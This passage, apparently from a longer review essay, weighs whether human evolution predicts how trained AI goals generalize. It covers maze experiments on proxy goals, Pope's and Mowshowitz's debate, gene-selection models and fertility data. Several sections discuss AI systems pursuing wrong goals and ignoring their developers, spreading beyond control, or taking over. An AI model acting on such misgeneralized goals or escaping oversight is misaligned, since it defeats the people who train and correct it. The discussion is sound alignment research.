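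How well a goal generalizes may also depend on what an agent learned earlier. Brown and Young trained 12 agents, each to find one coloured shape in a maze. They then trained copies of each agent to find a second object, producing another 96 agents. After the second stage, the agents still valued the features they had learned to value in the first, even when the second goal did not share those features. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, because there is no training pressure to remove an old preference that does not reduce reward in the new mazes.

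If the second object shared a feature with the first, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on red crosses and then red rings would probably care more about red and less about rings than one trained on black crosses first. Swapping the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

But Brown and Young could also predict many of these preferences from the training history alone. Their model represents an agent by a few numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers. So, at least in mazes, an agent's goal is less of a free parameter than Soares's phrase implies. If developers can predict that training will produce a goal they don't want, they can change the training first.

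Theoretical work supports the possibility that goals generalize worse than capabilities. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same best policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere. It proves that some agent does well in training, stays capable in all the other situations, and pursues the wrong goal in at least one of them. Training that rewards only behaviour could produce either that agent or one with the right goal, and the proof doesn't show which is more likely.

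Other research gives reasons to expect competence and goals to improve together. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets for themselves and then evaluate them. Such an agent can mistake an unreachable target for a reachable one. Correcting these mistakes makes the agent more capable and less likely to choose a bad target. For agents of this design, part of what looks like a wrong goal is a mistake about the world, which experience can correct.

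Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to break proxies without knowing in advance what they were. For any maze, they define regret as

regret = the best achievable reward − the reward the agent gets.

An automated adversary looks for mazes where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on those. A mouse that ignores cheese and runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing them. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum falls at most ε short of the best possible reward under any mixture of the mazes, even one quite unlike the training mixture.

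In practice, ordinary training needed about 10% of the mazes to have cheese away from the corner, while every version of the adversary succeeded with 1%. The strongest version, which could edit mazes and calculate regret exactly, prevented the failure in all three test worlds even when only one training maze in 100,000 exposed the proxy.

The results were less encouraging in their version of keys and chests, which had three keys and ten chests in training, and ten keys and three chests in the test. Training with the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when the adversary had to estimate the best achievable reward from the agent's own past scores. With so few chests, the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance, so the adversary's estimates were too low.

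Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI does, because a more capable adversary will be better at finding mazes that expose a wrong goal. If they are right, greater ability could narrow the gap between the two curves. But the method needs a reliable reward for the true goal in every maze the adversary finds. A program can check whether the mouse reached the cheese, but in Soares's example OpenMind would have to judge actions in situations nobody on the team had thought of.

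None of these results shows how the gap changes with general ability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared agents in a maze with cheese and a dish after much longer training. Goal generalization improved slightly, the opposite of what the second reading would suggest. However, longer training in a single small world is a poor substitute for greater general ability.

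Supporters could reply that the sharp left turn comes only with much more general intelligence than any maze agent has. Soares wrote that he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of capability without such a turn, though he expected to recognize those thresholds only when he saw them. A supporter who dismisses unfavourable maze results for that reason can't also count the coin and cheese results as evidence for the reading.

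## Third reading: evolution is no evidence about gradient descent

The second reading treats the burst in human abilities as an example of what happens when a learner becomes capable enough. Pope attributes the burst to a peculiarity of natural selection that AI developers have no reason to copy, and concludes that it is no evidence about AI. Pope also explains why human desires diverged from fitness, but that argument is independent of the one about the burst.

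### A billion updates per generation

In most animal species, on Pope's account, what each generation learns is lost when it dies. Selection slightly changes how common each inherited trait is, and the next generation starts learning from scratch. Only genes carry information forward, so the species improves at the speed of the outer loop, however well its members learn.

Pope estimates how much learning this wastes by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one.

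Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. If only one ten-thousandth of a generation's learning enters culture, culture still gains about 120,000 updates per generation, so Pope concludes that it advances around 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The estimate counts updates but doesn't account for how much information each one carries. Still, the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If one part in a million were passed on, culture would still be about 1,200 times faster.

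This would explain why human abilities began to grow rapidly without any sudden improvement in the brain. Brains had been improving gradually for a long time, but this mattered little until people could build on what their predecessors had learned.

Pope sees no comparable reserve of wasted learning in AI. Developers spend most of their computing power on one large network, and each training step improves the network they intend to use. They don't train millions of small networks for a billion steps each, delete them all, and then make one small change to the design. Although they start each new model from scratch, each uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the latest, so reusing their training would not produce a burst.

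Pope still thinks AI abilities could grow fast, either because AIs do AI research or because they seek out training data that teaches them new skills. Pope expects both processes to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study in advance. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that culture produced the burst in a similar way, because humans worked out how to train other humans and created material to train them on. He also argues that an AI that matched human researchers, ran faster and worked in many copies could speed up progress by orders of magnitude.

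### Modern humans as new training runs

Pope's argument about values treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, because a brain keeps learning from birth to death. Comparing a forager with a modern city dweller shows how much a learner's values depend on where it grows up. People who worry about AI are instead asking what a fully trained agent does when its developers move it somewhere new.

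Some people did first encounter modern conditions as adults, though. The first women to take the contraceptive pill, which went on sale in 1960, had grown up without it. They were still learning, so they weren't frozen agents, but they didn't need a modern childhood to start separating sex from reproduction. Pope's distinction fits slow changes, such as a preference for smaller families, better than the quick adoption of a new technology.

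Mowshowitz accepts the distinction but isn't reassured by it. He argues that if learners starting fresh in new conditions end up with different values, then values depend heavily on the details of training, which developers will keep changing as they build more capable systems. Defenders of Pope's view can reply that developers choose the data and the rewards, whereas nobody chose a modern child's surroundings to promote reproductive fitness.

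### Three conditions for a repeat

Pope lists what an AI developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn from the same causes as the human one:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer whose own training signal makes no reference to human values. In the human case the inner optimizer is the brain's learning process, and its signal makes no reference to fitness.
2. Give the inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer one.
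3. Let it run without supervision or limits. Evolution never steps in during someone's life to correct what they are learning.

Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but other car makers learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

Mowshowitz objects to each condition. Once an inner optimizer exists, it makes no difference whether anyone created it deliberately or whether it is obvious. It doesn't need a billionfold advantage, as long as it is better at whatever matters. The third condition isn't quite true of humans. Reproduction has always limited culture to some extent, since a religious order whose members have no children can only grow so far. That control weakened as culture began to change faster than generations turned over. The human case might therefore repeat even with supervision, if the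 supervision can't keep up.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Pope's argument, because the list covers only the case where the same causes produce the same outcome again. But an AI could go wrong in other ways without meeting any of the conditions, so showing that AI training meets none of them is less reassuring than it looks.

### Unequal loops in machine learning

As evidence that nobody would want to meet the second condition, Pope cites research on meta-learning, in which an outer loop trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. A well-known method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), looks for good starting weights θ. For each task i, the inner loop takes one or more steps of gradient descent from θ:

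θᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop then changes θ so that the adapted networks do better:

new θ = θ − β∇(sum of Lᵢ(θᵢ) over the tasks)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on task i, and α and β are step sizes. The program throws away each θᵢ afterwards, much as death erases what an animal has learned.

According to Pope, MAML used between 10 and 40 times more computing power in its inner loop than in its outer loop. A follow-up paper, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation, and even after removing the inner loop itself. The outer loop had already found features that worked across the tasks, so the network had little left to learn on each one.

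Even a ratio of 40 is far smaller than a billion, and most of that extra work was unnecessary. This is decent evidence that developers gain little from a very unequal split. But it comes from small, similar tasks, where an inner learner has little to discover. An agent that spends months in an unfamiliar environment might benefit much more from learning on its own. The papers measured only task performance, so they offer no evidence on whether a longer inner loop makes an agent's goals drift further from the outer objective.

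### Evidence from an outcome nobody doubted

Mowshowitz disputes the claim that evolution is no evidence. He imagines a history in which civilization took millions of years to develop, with steady gains in ability, and people consciously worked mostly to spread their genes. He thinks it would be crazy for that not to change our expectations about AI. If that opposite history would have been evidence, then the actual history is evidence too.

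Bayes' theorem shows how much of this Pope can accept. Let A be the hypothesis that capable learners generally break away from whatever shaped them, and B the hypothesis that humans did so only because of features peculiar to evolution. Pope regards the human outcome as easy to predict from those features, so it was nearly certain under both hypotheses. With invented numbers:

| | Probability under A | Probability under B | Odds of A over B change by |
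|---|---|---|---|
| Humans break away from fitness | 0.99 | 0.95 | × 1.04 |
| Humans stay with fitness | 0.01 | 0.05 | × 0.2 |

The history in the thought experiment would have cut the odds of A to a fifth of what they were, but the actual history raises them by only 4%. So Mowshowitz can be right that the actual history is evidence, and Pope can be nearly right that it isn't. If the probability of the actual history under B were 0.3 instead of 0.95, it would more than triple the odds of A.

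They therefore disagree about whether someone who knew only how evolution works could have confidently predicted the human outcome. Pope made the prediction long after the event, when it is hard to tell a sound explanation from one that only seems plausible.

### Culture in other animals

Biology gives some reason to doubt that Pope has the full explanation. Some of what an animal learns can outlast it. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams for their offspring. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. In parts of the monkey's frontal and parietal cortex, about 10% of neurons respond to hand actions in this way, which suggests plenty of capacity for copying. If passing on learned behaviour was so valuable, and so many species could do some of it, it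 is unclear why no species before humans took full advantage of it.

Perhaps culture mattered because it was a second evolutionary process. Ideas vary, compete and spread through many brains at once, far faster than genes do. People acquired fire, symbolic language and trade through this process, and each was a large advantage in itself.

Suppose that reciting one particular string of 128 bits gave a person magical powers. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on 128 bits long before anyone found the right ones. The burst would then have depended on a lucky find, which nobody could predict from Pope's arithmetic, and nobody could rule out a similar find by AI systems.

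Pope's supporters can answer that very little accumulates through these animal channels. A beaver inherits a pond but no better way of building dams, and a monkey that copies a movement doesn't learn why it works. The explanation may well survive if it relies on cumulative improvement rather than mere transmission. But Pope's rule for discarding evolution applies only when people understand the mechanism, and at present they have a plausible account with serious rivals. That justifies giving the human burst little weight, but not disregarding it entirely.

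### The genome as training code

A different argument is that people have matched up the wrong parts of the two processes. In 2021 Byrnes proposed another matching in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, where AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can learn and think about as broadly as a person:

| Humans | AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running an agent |
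| Learning within a lifetime | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

Evolution has no row in this table because human engineers do its job. They write the learning algorithm and choose the reward.

Byrnes rejects only a specific version of the evolutionary analogy, in which an automated outer search finds an inner algorithm, does most of the design work, and produces one that is intelligent by itself. Byrnes expects AGI to match at most two of these three features. For instance, a search that only tunes settings in an algorithm people wrote doesn't do most of the design work.

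One reason is that engineers have invented things without copying evolution's search process. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds, but they didn't run an automated search over generations of body shapes. Another reason is that automated search works best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to design, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, which makes testing millions of them impractical. But they rest on fairly simple principles, so people can design them.

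People often confuse this argument with Pope's rule about known mechanisms. Under Pope's rule, forecasters should drop evolution, whereas Byrnes's table shows which part of the human story they should use. That part could easily support a pessimistic forecast. Ev, the designer in Byrnes's later story, writes a learning algorithm and innate drives and still fails to foresee what people do with them. In the 2021 essay, Byrnes expects very difficult problems with inner goals whichever way people build AGI, and doesn't say which way is safer.

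Pope likewise considers learning within a lifetime much more informative than evolution, but adds that this is a very low bar. This analogy would compare what a person's brain rewards with what the person comes to value. People don't simply maximize the activity of their reward circuits, and most would refuse a device that stimulated those circuits if using it meant killing someone they love. So even in the better analogy, the goal differs from the training signal, although many people are glad that it does.

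The table also depends on how developers work. In the earlier systems, a language model writes reward functions and an outer loop keeps the ones that lead to success, so an automated search does part of the work that the table assigns to engineers. If developers built their main products this way, natural selection would be a closer match for AI training, by the third reading's reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the disanalogy but draw a more pessimistic conclusion from it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from their book's online material, points out that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes and has to specify a whole brain. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1, a large language model from 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, roughly a thousand times as much. Gradient descent also adjusts every weight after each batch of examples,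 while selection can fix only a few bits per generation.

They think this shortage of space helped make people kind. Our ancestors did better if they seemed honest and friendly. Complete rules for when lying is safe would not fit into a few genes, so selection produced some people who really cared about honesty, which was simpler. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without friendliness. If they are right, the differences between the two processes undermine the reassuring evidence from human evolution as well as the alarming evidence. But their account of the origin of honesty is also a guess about evolution, with no more direct support than the guesses Pope objects to.

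### How similar the two searches are

Could gradient descent and natural selection be the same kind of process after all? In a simplified model, they nearly are. Represent a genome by a list of numbers x, with fitness f(x). Each generation has one mutant, x + δ, where δ is a small random change that is equally likely to point in any direction. The mutant replaces its parent with probability s(Δf), which rises with its advantage in fitness, Δf. For small mutations, Δf is about δ · ∇f(x), so the average change per generation is approximately

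s′(0) × σ² × ∇f(x),

where s′(0) is how steeply the probability rises at zero advantage, and σ² is the variance of the mutations in each direction. On average, then, the genome moves straight up the slope of fitness, as gradient descent moves straight down the slope of the loss.

For example, if a single trait has a fitness slope of 2 and mutations change it by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, a mutant's fitness advantage is +0.2 or −0.2. If the better mutant replaces its parent 55% of the time and the worse one 45% of the time, the trait changes by an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.005, toward higher fitness.

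The derivation assumes that fitness never depends on what other organisms do, that mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction, and that the population consists only of a parent and its offspring. A version of it works for larger populations if their genes mix thoroughly and they never split into separate species.

Critics of the model dispute how much the result means. Noise in ordinary AI training comes from using only a sample of the data at each step, while the model's noise comes from random mutations. If every example pushes two weights in the same direction, training always moves them together, but random mutations would change them independently. Also, almost any method that tests small changes and favours the better ones will climb the slope on average, so sharing this property is only a weak similarity.

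A more important limitation for the third reading is that the model describes how a loop searches, but not what it sets. In animals with brains, selection sets a genome, which works more like a reward function and a learning schedule than like finished behaviour. Pope argues that evolution acts on learners while gradient descent acts on the agent itself, and that argument would stand even if the mathematics were perfect. The result does refute a weaker objection, that selection can't resemble gradient descent because mutations are random.

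The two searches may also tend to find different solutions. In the online debate *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one participant points out that a mutation can lead to a process with millions of sequential steps if the process doesn't use much of the body's energy. Gradient descent in current networks favours circuits with few sequential steps. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 can perform only about 500 steps in sequence before it has to output a piece of text.

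The debate began with a list of ways the analogy holds. Species that adapt to a narrow niche do badly elsewhere, and networks that fit their training data too closely do badly on new data. Species in a new environment often lose structures they used in the old one, and networks trained on a second task often lose skills from the first. The participant replied that anyone who knows a little about deep learning can predict all of this without evolution, and that matching the two after the fact is weak support for the analogy. Brains have inspired several advances in AI, but the participant knew of none that came from evolution.

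### Breeders and dogs

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested a middle position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape training, and he thinks animal breeding would be a better one. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably turn out that way across the current range of human abilities. With careful breeders, the method might break down only far beyond that range.

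After Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, other critics developed the analogy using dogs. Dogs now have a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and most breeds rarely attack people unprompted. Gradient descent should do even better, because it adjusts each weight directly instead of relying on chance mutations.

The same critics admit that a superintelligent dog might not be safe, because it could decide to replace its owners with beings better at throwing balls.

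Defenders of the book reply that training could leave an AI with conspicuous traits that its developers never thought to test for. A tiger's fur is bright orange, but its prey can't easily tell orange from green, so hunting didn't select against the colour. Even breeders with a clear aim can get traits they didn't intend, as when bulldog breeders got the faces they wanted along with breathing problems. Against this, developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and networks tend to learn fairly simple rules that fit them, so an untested trait need not be arbitrary.

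Dogs give little support to the view that evolution is no evidence about gradient descent. Breeding still involves two loops, selection on genes and learning by each puppy. Dogs are also some evidence against the idea that having two loops causes the mismatch, because they are tolerably well aligned. They suggest that the choice of what to select for, and where, matters at least as much. But dogs have hardly faced a test like the one humans set themselves, because they mostly live in the kind of home people bred them for and their owners can correct them.

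Pope would prefer to base forecasts on AI itself. His 2023 essay lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and he expects none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. Anyone can check this by picking one of the 88 pairs at random. Mowshowitz counts this as some evidence but not much, because the systems were all of similar ability and the worry is about far more capable ones.

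### The paired-worlds test

On the third reading, evolution is no evidence about gradient descent, so no result from a simulation of evolution alone can count against it. Evolved foragers might keep eating sweet food until they die out, or switch to bland food at once, and either result would be consistent with the reading. To test it, an experimenter has to see whether results from two-loop training help to forecast results from one-loop training.

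An experimenter could create many versions of the sweet-food world, varying how reliably sweetness marks nutritious food in the old world, how much nutrition it takes to produce an offspring, how long agents live and how far away they can detect sweetness. In each version, the experimenter would evolve a reward function for one set of agents and use gradient descent to train another set directly on births. Both sets would then face the same new world.

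The evolved agents should be raised from scratch there, while the directly trained agents stay frozen. People make the same comparison when they reason from modern humans to an AI that its developers have trained and released. Repeating the test with both kinds frozen would show whether any difference comes from the number of loops or from the fresh start.

Even if the third reading is right, the two sets of scores will probably be correlated. The more reliable sweetness was in the old world, the less reason either kind of agent had to learn anything else, so goal retention should fall for both. The experimenter therefore has to remove the effect of that reliability. The simplest measure is the partial correlation,

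(r₁₂ − r₁ₖr₂ₖ) / √((1 − r₁ₖ²)(1 − r₂ₖ²)).

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between one-loop and two-loop goal retention across worlds, and r₁ₖ and r₂ₖ are their respective correlations with the reliability of sweetness. Suppose r₁ₖ is −0.80 and r₂ₖ is −0.75. If r₁₂ is 0.60, the partial correlation is zero, so the evolved agents' scores add nothing to the forecast even though they correlate fairly well with the other agents' scores. If r₁₂ is 0.80, the partial correlation is about 0.50, which counts against the third reading.

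A result near zero means little unless there are many worlds. With 30 worlds, chance alone would produce a partial correlation stronger than 0.37, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. With 200, that cutoff drops to about 0.14. The formula also assumes straight-line relationships, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that proxy-seeking could disappear fairly abruptly once enough training levels exposed the proxy. If both kinds of agent had such a threshold, a straight line would leave some of that shared pattern unexplained, which would make the evolved agents look more informative than they are. It would be safer to fit a flexible curve and check its forecasts on worlds left out of the fit.

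Supporters could also rescue their view after the fact by giving the forecaster more information. Suppose worlds with rare births produce strong proxies under both kinds of training. The evolved agents would then improve the forecast, but only until someone told the forecaster how rare births were. Adding enough known facts can make almost any source of evidence redundant, much as a little knowledge of deep learning made evolution redundant in the online debate. The experimenter should therefore list in advance what the forecaster is allowed to know.

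No existing results can replace this test. The simulations of evolved rewards never moved agents to a world where the old proxy failed, and the experiments with coins, cheese and keys had no outer loop that set rewards. Those one-loop experiments do show that direct training can produce strong proxies, which is evidence against inferring from the third reading that gradient descent will keep goals intact. They don't contradict Pope's claim about evidence, because they showed the problem without using evidence from evolution.

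### Frozen agents and newborns

Pope's argument about separate training runs implies that moving a trained agent into a new world and raising a newborn there can give different results. Whether they do in the sweet-food world depends on a detail of the inherited reward function. Suppose it gives one point per sweet item and w points per birth. In the new world, 10% of sweet items and 90% of bland ones are nutritious, and an offspring takes 20 units, so on average

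- a sweet item earns 1 + 0.1w/20 points;
- a bland item earns 0.9w/20 points.

Bland food earns more if w is above 25. A newborn with w = 40 that lives long enough to learn from its births should therefore come to prefer bland food, while one with w = 10 should stick to sweets. If these agents gather 300 items each and go by taste alone, their goal retention would be:

| Points per birth | Frozen | Raised afresh |
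|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the old world, agents with either reward function prefer sweet food, so the outer loop selects only weakly between the two functions. The outcome for later generations then depends on a number that had little effect on which agents were selected.

A one-loop agent inherits no reward function. If the experimenter trains a new network on births in the new world, the reward is correct there, and the agent should learn to eat bland food. The third reading therefore predicts a large gap between two-loop and one-loop agents when both start as newborns. If two-loop newborns did about as well as one-loop newborns across most worlds, the inherited rewards would not be causing the lasting mismatch that Pope attributes to them. If frozen and newborn two-loop agents scored about the same in every world, Pope would still be right that modern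 humans are new training runs, but that would not affect how far they stray from fitness.

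## Fourth reading: humans remain largely aligned with reproduction

Pope would leave human evolution out of forecasts about AI. Supporters of the fourth reading would keep it in, because they count it as a success. They measure success in three different ways, and most of their critics use a fourth:

| Yardstick | Who uses it | What would count as failure | Humans so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total numbers | Cannell | the species dies out, or nearly does | about eight billion people |
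| Selected traits | Sotala | people lose the desires that selection gave their ancestors | most people still have or want children |
| Continued existence | Grace | humanity and everything important about it disappear | still here, and might settle other planets |
| Relative frequency | most critics | people pass up chances to make their genes more common | most people pass up many |

### Counting people

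Cannell scores extinction at 0, a typical great ape species at 1, and humans above 10,000. With a human population of eight billion, a score above 10,000 implies that a typical great ape species has fewer than 800,000 members.

Success on this scale only means avoiding disaster, because Cannell is answering people who expect AI to kill everyone. He asks whether evolution produced a comparable disaster, such as a species that became so intelligent that it stopped having children and died out. He would count even a few million surviving humans as a partial success. When a commenter guessed that humanity would achieve about 1% of what was possible by evolution's standard, Cannell replied that nobody calls the world's richest people failures at being rich, though they may have $100 billion when one person could conceivably own $100 trillion.

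This standard is compatible with very low goal retention. The sweet-seeking foragers in the new world have 1.5 offspring each when they could have 15, but their population still grows by half every generation, so they would count as a success by Cannell's standard.

Cannell defended this view in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue with the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre. He argued that many individuals in any species leave no offspring, and that selection depends on those failures. He judged success by the species, which can do well even if nearly every member wants the wrong thing. TekhneMakre replied that the question is whether people would have had more children if they had been trying to, and that many obviously would have. Cannell thought this made no difference, because dying young and choosing not to have children are both failures to reproduce. But the distinction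 matters to the analogy with AI, because developers want to know what an AI will try to do.

TekhneMakre also doubted that the large population shows what people want, arguing that people invent technology for their own purposes, that technology makes them powerful, and that for now humanity grows in number as it grows in power. Cannell objected that "for now" assumes the conclusion, because only the past is evidence. That seems too strict, since what people want today is also a fact about the past and present, and TekhneMakre counted it as evidence of what their power will lead to.

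The dialogue did convince TekhneMakre that evolution has no goals for humans to be misaligned with, because it doesn't plan or compare possible futures. TekhneMakre now prefers the term "selection-misalignment", meaning that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced a planner that pursues another. The first two readings require only selection-misalignment.

Cannell expects a large population of AIs to turn out reasonably well for the same reason that a large population of humans did, because individual oddities average out. He is less optimistic about a single AI that suddenly takes over the world, which he compares to one medieval person gaining magical powers. He put the chance that such a person's world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50% and 90%, and said this still meant a high probability of doom.

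### Two genes

The main objection to counting people is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to population size. In a comment on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, TekhneMakre illustrated this with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of A slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. Gene B does the reverse.

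Suppose, for example, that carriers of A have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, and that A lowers everyone's reproduction in proportion to how common it is, reaching 10% when everyone carries it. Without A, the population would stay the same size. Once everyone carries A, each generation is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times the size of the previous one, so the population shrinks by 5.5% a generation.

A spreads anyway. If it starts in 1% of a population of a million, the results are roughly:

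| Generation | Share carrying A | Carriers | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 92 | 47% | 240,000 | 520,000 |
| 188 | 99% | 5,600 | 5,600 |

Gene B would be good for the species. If carriers had 5% fewer offspring, but everyone's reproduction rose by 10% once the whole population carried B, a population of carriers would grow by 4.5% a generation (0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045). B would still disappear, because non-carriers would always have more offspring than carriers.

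The Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population, shows why the shared harm has no effect on A's spread. If offspring always inherit the gene, the change in A's share p from one generation to the next is

Δp = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, w is an individual's number of offspring, and w̄ is the average of w. Let c be the factor by which A has lowered everyone's reproduction. The covariance is then 0.05c × p(1 − p) and the average is c(1 + 0.05p), so c cancels:

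Δp = 0.05p(1 − p) / (1 + 0.05p).

A would therefore spread just as fast if it halved everyone's reproduction.

Cannell replied that A could fail in the long run by being too successful. A species consists of many local groups that exchange few members, so groups without A can outlast groups that have it. Organisms have also evolved defences against genes that spread at their expense. Cannell's argument can hold under the right conditions. After 50 generations, an isolated group in which everyone carries A would shrink to about 6% of its original size, while a group without A would stay the same size. But a single carrier who moves into the group without A can start the same decline there. TekhneMakre answered that nearly all the selection that shaped humans was between genes within a population, and very little was between species or large groups.

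Another commenter raised the opposite objection to relative frequency, that a gene which cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. That is absurd as a definition of success, but it is a fair description of what selection does. For example, some real genes, called gene drives, spread because they are inherited by more than the expected share of offspring, whether or not this helps the species.

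So relative frequency better explains what shaped human desires, while total numbers are a measure Cannell applied to the result. He says the choice between the two measures is a detail, because humans aren't a failure by any reasonable measure. But people who knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes are failing by relative frequency, in the way his critics describe.

The table also shows that the timing of the count matters. In generation 92 there are 24 times as many carriers of A as at the start, so someone who counted then might call A a great success.

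### Whatever continues to exist

Grace avoids the problem of the two genes by using a broader idea of selection, which favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas that people remember, tools that they can copy, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Grace is surprised that humanity has a decent chance of spreading to other galaxies, because human desires are rough urges that worked 200,000 years ago and could easily have stopped working by now. But a species that cared only about its own survival would probably do better, and humans may still wipe themselves out.

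Critics say this is group selection under another name. Group selection is the idea that traits evolve because they benefit the group, and most biologists give it a small role at best. Selection within a population can favour individuals who are driving the whole group to extinction, as carriers of gene A do, and the Price equation does not count a population's survival as a benefit.

In Grace's defence, the argument doesn't depend on group selection having designed human desires. The species we see are the ones that lasted, whatever made them able to last. But this filter acts on species whose traits have already formed, so it doesn't explain why a particular species' members would want it to last.

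A stronger objection to the lesson for AI is that surviving and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable species would probably do both whatever it wanted. An AI that spread across the galaxy while ignoring its developers' wishes would also score very well on continued existence. Grace's measure therefore supports the prediction that AI systems will be good at surviving, but not that they will do what people trained them to do.

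### The desires that selection favoured

Sotala's version best fits how selection works, because it doesn't treat fitness as a goal. Selection favours different traits in different surroundings. The dark wings that helped moths in sooty cities became a disadvantage once the air was cleaner. Some bacteria gain by producing a poison and its antidote, until all the survivors are immune. Making the poison then wastes energy, and later so does making the antidote. Once no bacteria are protected, the poison is useful again. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given moment. A breeder who picks pale moths is selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say the breeder is selecting for fitness.

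If selection gave people the desire to have sex, have children and look after them, the test is whether people still have those desires, and they mostly do. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78% either had children or wanted them.

Sotala's evidence that people have always limited their families includes the case of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, among whom anthropologists recorded 54 killings of newborns in 141 births. Children are a burden to people on the move, but on a farm they can work. On this account, a modern city couple who stop at one child may be following the same inherited rule as their ancestors, in surroundings where it leads to a small family.

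A critic of the essay accepted nearly all of this but was not reassured, because the worry had always been that old desires would have new consequences. Selection also isn't random. Moths became darker because dark moths survived better, so survival and reproduction explain the whole sequence of changes, which no single colour can do.

The critic also pointed out that some desires specify very little about behaviour. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death once led people to try unfamiliar plants and nurse sick relatives, and later to eradicate smallpox through laboratories and international campaigns that had no precedent.

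In reply, Sotala accepts the weak claim that behaviour may drift away from its original purpose when circumstances change. Sotala rejects the strong claim that human behaviour has become completely divorced from what selection favoured, and that developers should therefore expect something just as extreme from AI. Sotala adds that developers could train an AI towards one goal from the start, whereas selection gave people many competing goals. That last point is less convincing than the rest, because training for one goal can still produce an AI that pursues a proxy for it.

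### Births today

Falling birth rates are the obvious evidence against all three versions. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.25 live births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Replacement fertility, the level at which a population eventually stops growing or shrinking, is about 2.1 in rich countries and slightly higher in countries where more children die. According to Pew Research Center, Africa, at 4.0 births per woman, is the only region still above the global replacement level.

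The UN may be overestimating current births. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility as of 2026 (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). They expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056 (IntelliNews, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*), whereas the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

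Annual birth rates can mislead when women postpone having children. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) therefore also looks at how many children women had over their lifetimes. In countries where that number had become low, it had not recovered. Geruso and Spears consider persistently low fertility likely.

How this affects the fourth reading depends on how success is measured. Cannell measures it by total population, which is still rising, so he can call humans a success to date, but that case will weaken if the population peaks and keeps falling. If success is measured by relative gene frequency, the evidence against alignment is that many people have fewer children than they could while others around them have more. A low average is not evidence by that measure, because if every couple had exactly one child, no gene would become less frequent.

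Commenters under Cannell's essay added that wealthy and educated people, who have the most freedom, choose to have the fewest children. That fits TekhneMakre's argument that people reproduce less once they can do as they like. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated in poor and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Greater freedom may be part of the explanation there too, but wealth can't fully explain the fall.

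### Whether selection is correcting the trend

Cannell thinks evolution has a fallback if other drives stop producing enough children, because some people consciously want many descendants and the genes behind that wish would spread. This requires the wish to be partly genetic, and there is some evidence that it is. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Fertility Expectations and Outcomes* (Rodgers and Doughty, 2000) compared relatives in a large American survey and found that genes influenced how many children people wanted and expected, while growing up in the same family had almost no effect.

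Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, worked out what would follow. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes. For the number of children people have, most estimates in modern populations are between 0.2 and 0.4. Collins and Page assumed that each generation changes by

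change in average family size = h² × (θ − f),

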